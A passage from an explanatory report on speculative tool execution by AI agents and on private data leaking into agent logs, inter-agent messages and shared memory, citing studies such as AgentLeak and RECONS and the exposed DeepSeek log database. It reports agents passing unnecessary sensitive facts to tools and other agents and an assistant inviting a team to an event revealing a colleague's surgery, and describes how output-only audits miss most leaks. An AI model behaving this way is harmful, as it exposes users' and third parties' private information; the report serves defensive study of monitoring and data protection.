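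The zero in the last row is guaranteed because the gate never runs unsafe drafts early. The more useful result is that the gate delayed about 41 correct calls per stream and kept the other 214 harmless early runs. The researchers assigned the severity scores using their own judgment, but the policies rank in the same order if every mistake counts equally.

### The commit point in a spoken request

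A voice assistant that acts before the user has finished speaking has to cope with sentences like "Email the report to Maya, no, to Maria." Hooper and colleagues number each tool call. The model can replace a call by writing a new one with the same number, or cancel it. Tools that only read can run immediately. Tools that change something wait for the commit point, which comes when two things have happened:

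- The user has finished speaking.
- The model has either written a call with a higher number than any before it or paused. Hooper and colleagues take both as signs that it has finished revising the earlier calls.

In the example, the assistant can look up Maya's address while the user is still speaking. When the correction arrives, the model rewrites the email call, so Maya never receives the report. The assistant still saves time on the email, because the model chooses the tool and prepares its arguments before the commit point.

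### Running the call in a copy

Software can run some file-changing calls early by isolating them. TomasuLLM gives each predicted call a private copy of the workspace, so its edits don't affect the real files. When the main model reaches that step, TomasuLLM checks that the model makes the same call and that the files the call read haven't changed. It copies the results into the real workspace only if both are true, and does so in the order of the main model's calls.

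TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast as an ordinary agent on 100 software repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. In 4,010 checked decisions, it never accepted a result it should have rejected.

AOSPEC is similar but also lets the model continue from a predicted result while the real tool is running. Chen, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and found that it reduced the average time by 11.8% for a model writing 50 tokens a second and by 32.5% for one writing 1,000. Tools take up a larger share of the time when the model is faster. *BunshinRL* (2026) uses isolated copies while training agents, and returns to a saved copy of the workspace when a prediction fails.

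A copy of the workspace can isolate changes to files, but not messages that have left the machine. TomasuLLM therefore blocks network sends during early runs, and AOSPEC excludes effects that it can't isolate.

### A flight search, a draft booking and a bank transfer

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to find a Friday flight to Lisbon, prepare a booking, and send Ana 150 euros for her share of the hotel.

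| Call | Run it early? | If the guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flight search | Yes | Discard the results |
| Draft booking | Yes, if the draft stays in the assistant's own storage | Delete the draft |
| Bank transfer | No | Ana may have to agree to send the money back |

The draft booking needs the most care because "draft" can mean several things. Filling in a form and saving it affects nobody outside, but asking the airline to hold a seat stops other customers from buying it. *Atomix* (2026) describes a trip in which the flight hold is refundable, cancelling the hotel incurs a fee, and the confirmation email can't be unsent. A developer who treats all three as "bookings" would probably let the assistant do too much before the check is finished.

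The assistant can still prepare the transfer early by looking up Ana's account number, filling in the amount and showing the user a confirmation screen. When the user approves, only the payment remains.

### Who labels the tools

All of these decisions depend on someone describing each tool correctly. Hooper and colleagues sorted their tools by hand, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their gate relies on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool, SPECMEM treats it as unsafe, which only causes a delay. A wrong label is worse than a missing one. If the 124 mistakes in the simulation were spread evenly over its 14 unsafe tools, marking one of them as safe would let through about nine wrong calls in every 400.

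Such errors are easy to make. The developer of Priya's assistant might mark the calendar tool as safe because it can delete an event, and overlook that creating one sends invitations to twelve people. Some tools don't fit a single label, since a shell tool can either list files or erase them.

Song and colleagues suggest judging such tools call by call. Their example is a payment that is safe only if it carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. But the key only prevents a duplicate payment and doesn't help if the first payment goes to the wrong person, so by their own argument about deleted files, this call should also wait until the check is finished.

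### What a read-only call reveals

A search doesn't change anything in the user's account, but the search provider learns what the agent looked for. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, which it needs. It also guesses what might come next and looks up available apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. The answer uses none of the extra results, but the companies that received the queries can infer that the user may be facing eviction and short of money.

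Mohammadi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the calls that an outside provider would see in 30 invented tasks, and asked it to infer a sensitive fact about each user. It succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made speculative calls. Allowing only read-only tools left the figure at 97%. Cleaning up the record afterwards didn't change it either, because the provider had already seen the queries.

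Changes helped only if they were made before the call went out. Rewriting sensitive queries in general terms reduced the success rate to 53%, and sending them to an internal substitute reduced it to 42%. Poor results from the substitute can make the answer worse.

The first condition of the rule is therefore incomplete. The flight search is harmless if it is wrong, but a speculative search for cancer clinics may not be. For searches like that, software should wait until the agent needs the result, or use a source that the company controls. Wang and colleagues' system would do neither, because it runs look-ups immediately and can accept a series of them without review.

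### A correct prediction can still be harmful

Speculative systems check whether the main model would have made the same call. TomasuLLM had no wrong acceptances, which means that early execution didn't change the outcome of the task. If the main model decides to do something harmful, a correct prediction only makes it happen sooner. Song and colleagues say they mean safety "in the systems sense, not content moderation".

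The commit point has the same limitation. It shows that the user has finished speaking and the model has finished revising, but a separate safety check may still be running. A developer who wants both kinds of protection has to hold the call until the model has confirmed it and the safety check has passed. *Cordon* (2026) comes close to this by keeping external effects staged until the whole transaction is valid under the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy.

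Waiting for the safety check doesn't have to be slow, because the check can start as soon as the software has a predicted call. If the model then writes exactly that call, the verdict may already be there. Otherwise the check has to run again on the new arguments, which adds 50 to 100 milliseconds by Microsoft's estimate.

With SPECMEM's gate alone, Priya's assistant would have held the event titled "Daniel away (surgery)" until the model confirmed it, and then invited the whole team. A safety check could have stopped the call, but only if the check had access to the invitee list and a rule that the reason for someone's leave is private.

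## Drafts and inner messages kept in agent logs

A safety check can block a tool call without removing it from the agent log. If a check had blocked the event titled "Daniel away (surgery)", the log would still contain the title, the twelve invitees and probably the reason for the block, and anyone who later read the log would learn about the surgery.

### What the log holds and who can read it

Besides the reasoning, the tool calls and the messages between agents, a log can keep material that a check later rejected or that the agent never used:

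- drafts that a check rejected, and predicted tool calls that the software discarded;
- fields in a tool's result that the agent never used;
- text that the application showed to the user and then withdrew.

Removing a refused exchange from the conversation history changes only what the model reads next, so the exchange remains in the log. An engineer who had no part in the conversation can still read a retracted answer there after the user no longer can.

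The possible readers of agent logs include the developer's engineers and any outside monitoring service. According to *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), they also include the companies that run the servers, employees who misuse a valid login, and attackers who break into one part of a system and move on to others.

### AgentLeak's seven channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured what a group of agents exposes besides its answer. They wrote 1,000 tasks, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In one task, the agents must schedule a patient's follow-up appointment and check the insurance with the billing department. A typical task came with 29 sensitive facts, but the agents needed only three. Two experts in each field decided which facts were necessary, and any other fact that appeared in a channel counted as a leak.

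Five models did each task twice, once alone and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. After 21 failures, this left 4,979 runs. The large-scale results cover only three of the seven channels:

| Channel | What they measured | Share with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | All 4,979 runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | All 4,979 runs | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | All 4,979 runs | 46.7% |
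| Tool inputs | 100 tasks per model | 62–86%, depending on the model |
| System logs | 100 tasks per model | Higher than for tool inputs |
| Tool outputs | A demonstration program | No rate |
| Files and stored records | A demonstration program | No rate |

"System logs" here means operational records and the reasoning they contain. A full agent log would include copies of what passed through all seven channels.

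Agents working in pairs leaked in fewer of their final outputs than a single agent, which leaked in 43.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain part of the improvement. The pairs also sent each other messages, which a single agent has no need to do, and 68.9% of their runs leaked in at least one of the three main channels.

In the smaller sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put sensitive facts into tool inputs in 74% of tasks and into logs in 85%. It sometimes considered a fact in its reasoning and then left it out of the tool call, but the fact still appeared in the log.

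### Where the 41.7% comes from

El Yagoubi and colleagues write that audits of final outputs alone miss 41.7% of violations. What they counted was runs in which the final output was clean but the messages or the memory leaked. There were 2,076 of these, which is 41.7% of all 4,979 runs, including those that leaked nothing. Every run falls into one of three groups:

- 27.2% leaked in the final output, nearly always in the messages as well.
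- 41.7% leaked only in the messages or the memory.
- 31.1% leaked in none of the three channels.

The share of leaking runs that an output-only audit misses is therefore

41.7 / (27.2 + 41.7) ≈ 61%.

So the usual summary understates the problem. The last column of the next table applies the same calculation to each model.

| Model | Output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking runs an output-only audit misses |
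|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both channels, but an output-only audit would miss a larger share of its leaking runs than of any other model's. Training or filtering a model until its answers look clean makes output-only audits less informative. In a separate test of defences, a filter on the final output cut the leak rate there from 48% to 1% but left the rate in messages and memory at 31%.

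Under the study's strict definition, a scheduling agent leaks data if it sends another agent the patient's whole medical history when the appointment date would be enough, even if no person ever reads the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues call this a policy violation and distinguish it from a breach, in which data reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The 68.8% therefore measures how much unnecessary data is kept where a breach could expose it.

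Simulated attacks don't explain why messages leaked more often in the main test than in a smaller test of four popular agent toolkits, where the rate was 28 to 35%. The researchers give that explanation, but half of the main tasks involved no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those. The two tests must differ in some other way, such as the tasks or how the agents were set up. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

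### How the arrangement of agents changes who learns what

AgentLeak tested only pairs of agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reran 485 AgentLeak tasks with up to ten agents in different arrangements. They gave the added agents no permission to see the protected facts, then counted how often such a fact reached at least one of them.

The rate is zero by definition with the original two agents, because there is no new agent to tell. It was 34 to 39% when one coordinator directed six workers, 43 to 48% when every agent could message every other, and 50 to 52% in a hierarchy of seven. The share of tasks with an unauthorised disclosure anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. Adding agents mainly spread the same facts to more recipients, and a log that records every message would also store more copies of them.

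These figures are for one model, Qwen3-32B, in one toolkit, LangGraph. With larger groups, GPT-5-mini passed facts to added agents in 57 to 66% of tasks and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9 to 12%. The toolkit mattered even more, with leakage across eight toolkits ranging from 0.3% with Google's to 43.4% with AutoGen. Because leakage varies this much by model and toolkit, a developer can't determine the risk from a diagram of the agents.

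The difference is probably due in part to how each toolkit passes information along. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. In the hierarchy, facts reached an added agent in 56% of LangGraph runs when at least one added agent was a single step away, and in 60% when all of them were further away. AutoGen's agents have to repeat a fact in each new message, and the corresponding rates were 34% and 3%.

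Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the exchange disclosed a protected fact 26% of the time. No other kind of message did so more than 3% of the time. A developer who wants fewer secrets in messages and logs could start by having ordinary software do these confirmations.

### Cleaning messages by recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram's remedy, RECONS, checks each message before delivery. It looks for protected facts and replaces any that the recipient isn't allowed to see. Depending on the fact, the replacement is an encrypted number in the same format, a consistent pseudonym, vaguer wording or a blank.

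They compared it with blanket redaction, which blanks every protected fact it finds:

| Method | Forbidden facts still readable | Permitted facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio, a standard redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS hides about as much as blanket redaction and keeps far more of the facts agents are permitted to share. But the last column is based on only 303 permitted facts, from 10 of the 405 test tasks. It's also unclear whether knowing the recipient produced the gain, because a simpler version that used one fixed list of permitted facts for all recipients kept 100% of those facts and left 29.81% of the forbidden ones readable, barely more than RECONS.

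Both methods fail mostly because they don't detect a fact at all. Undetected facts made up 95.5% of the forbidden facts that RECONS let through. RECONS left 18% of names and addresses readable, but 56% of facts that depend on context, such as a diagnosis, a legal strategy or Daniel's back surgery.

Cleaning text according to its recipient is also poorly suited to logs, because a log entry has no specified recipient and might later be read by an engineer, an auditor or a thief. For logs, RECONS falls back on its list of permitted facts. About 20% of the forbidden facts stayed readable, compared with 17% under blanket redaction.

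### A million log entries without a password

In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys for software access and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz reported the problem, and DeepSeek promptly closed the database.

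Nobody needed to trick a model or defeat a safety filter. Even if an operator holds every answer until it passes a check, the rejected answers can still be exposed if the database storing them is left unsecured.

If the logs recorded everything the model wrote, the database also held the answers that DeepSeek's chatbot was deleting from users' screens at the time. Wiz limited its queries for ethical reasons and didn't report whether the database contained any of these answers. Wiz also didn't establish whether anyone else had found the database first.

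### Keep the record or keep it small

People who investigate failures want full records because the details can affect which repair they choose. Suppose Daniel asks how his team found out about the surgery. With a full log, an engineer can see that the leave tool returned the reason for his leave, that the model put it in the event title, and that no check covered the call. Without the tool results and arguments, the engineer would see only that the assistant read a leave record and created an event.

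AgentLeak supports this position, because nobody could have measured leaks in messages without recording the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend that companies in regulated fields log every channel before they deploy a system, even though their results show how much sensitive data those logs would contain. They also recommend setting rules for how long to keep the logs.

The opposing view is that companies shouldn't store the full text of every run, because they can't leak what they never stored and most runs go well, so nobody will ever need their full text. This view matches the defaults of OpenTelemetry, an open project whose conventions many monitoring tools follow. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer asks for them. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional.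 The remaining record contains information such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the names of the tools.

As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions advised against recording message text by default. The project has since moved the conventions to a separate location, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*. The conventions are only advice, and some products, such as OpenAI's agent toolkit and its logging add-on, store the text by default. Developers should check whether their monitoring software leaves it out.

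The conventions also didn't yet cover how to record streamed pieces and had only a note that the section was still to be written. An investigator looking into a retracted answer needs to know which words reached the screen and when, which a log of the complete output doesn't show.

### What European law requires

The law supports both sides, but the relevant rules take effect on different dates. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. High-risk uses include hiring and pricing health insurance. The insurer's assistant that must ignore diagnoses when it sets a price could therefore fall under these rules, while Priya's leave assistant probably wouldn't.

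These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. The Council of the EU gives the exact date for the Annex III uses as 2 December 2027.

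The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits personal data to what a purpose requires, forbids keeping it in identifiable form longer than necessary, and requires companies to build these limits into their systems. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that on a strict reading, an agent that sends another agent unnecessary personal data may break these rules even if nobody outside the system sees it. They add that this isn't legal advice and that regulators haven't settled how the rules apply to messages between agents.

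European developers must minimise personal data, but the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems does not apply yet. Under the GDPR, though, companies must also show that they comply and report serious breaches, which is hard without records. The two laws can be compatible because the AI Act requires a record of events, which doesn't always need to include their full text. For example, a company can delete a calendar event's title but keep the entry "The assistant created a calendar event at 10:42" in its log for six months.

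### Redaction, separate stores and deletion dates

A company can redact text before storing it. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow developers to use their own code to change messages before anything else records them. Replacing names with pseudonyms is more useful than blanking them out, because if "Daniel" becomes "Person 7" everywhere, an engineer can still follow one person through the log.

Unlike cleaning live messages, redacting the stored copy doesn't disrupt the agents' work, because they have already done it with the originals. When El Yagoubi and colleagues cleaned live messages and memory, leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. If only the log is redacted, however, the agents still see the data.

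Simple redaction misses most leaks. In AgentLeak's test, searching for planted markers and known formats, such as card numbers, found 18% of them. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93%, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Most leaks were paraphrases, like "is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code. A judge is slow and expensive, but log entries aren't needed immediately, so the company can run the judge in the background, provided that the raw text stays inaccessible until the judge has finished.

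OpenTelemetry recommends that production services handling sensitive data store the text separately, under its own access rules, and keep only a reference to it in the ordinary log. An engineer can then investigate why the assistant is slow without seeing Daniel's name. DeepSeek's open table mixed chats with operational data. If it had held references to the chats instead, the same mistake would have exposed far fewer private conversations, as long as the second store had a password.

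Access rules can also require people to give a reason and get a second person's approval before opening the text, and the company can record who opened it. These measures protect better against curious employees than against an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account. Encryption helps against such an attacker if the company stores the keys separately.

Deleting logs sooner reduces the damage when other measures fail, but a new service has to delete them very soon for this to make much difference. DeepSeek's earliest log entries were about three weeks old when Wiz published its findings, so deleting entries after 30 days would have removed none of them. Deleting them after seven days would have removed about two thirds if they were spread evenly over the three weeks, but the share was probably smaller because the chatbot was gaining users quickly that month.

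Deleting logs early also removes evidence of harms that take time to surface. If the assistant sent the invitations on 20 April and Daniel learned of them when he returned on 25 May, a 30-day limit would have erased the text five days before he found out. A company can partly avoid this by keeping logs longer when a check flags the run or a user complains about it. That wouldn't have saved Daniel's log, because the final check passed the answer and nobody complained in time.

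The measures work better together. The number of private facts that a thief could read is roughly

facts logged per day × days kept × share that redaction misses.

Suppose a service logs 10,000 private facts a day. If it keeps everything for six months without redaction, a thief could read about 1.8 million of them. If it keeps the text for only 30 days and redaction misses 20%, as RECONS did in logs, a thief could read 60,000, about 3% as many. The service could still keep a record of events, without the text, for the full six months.
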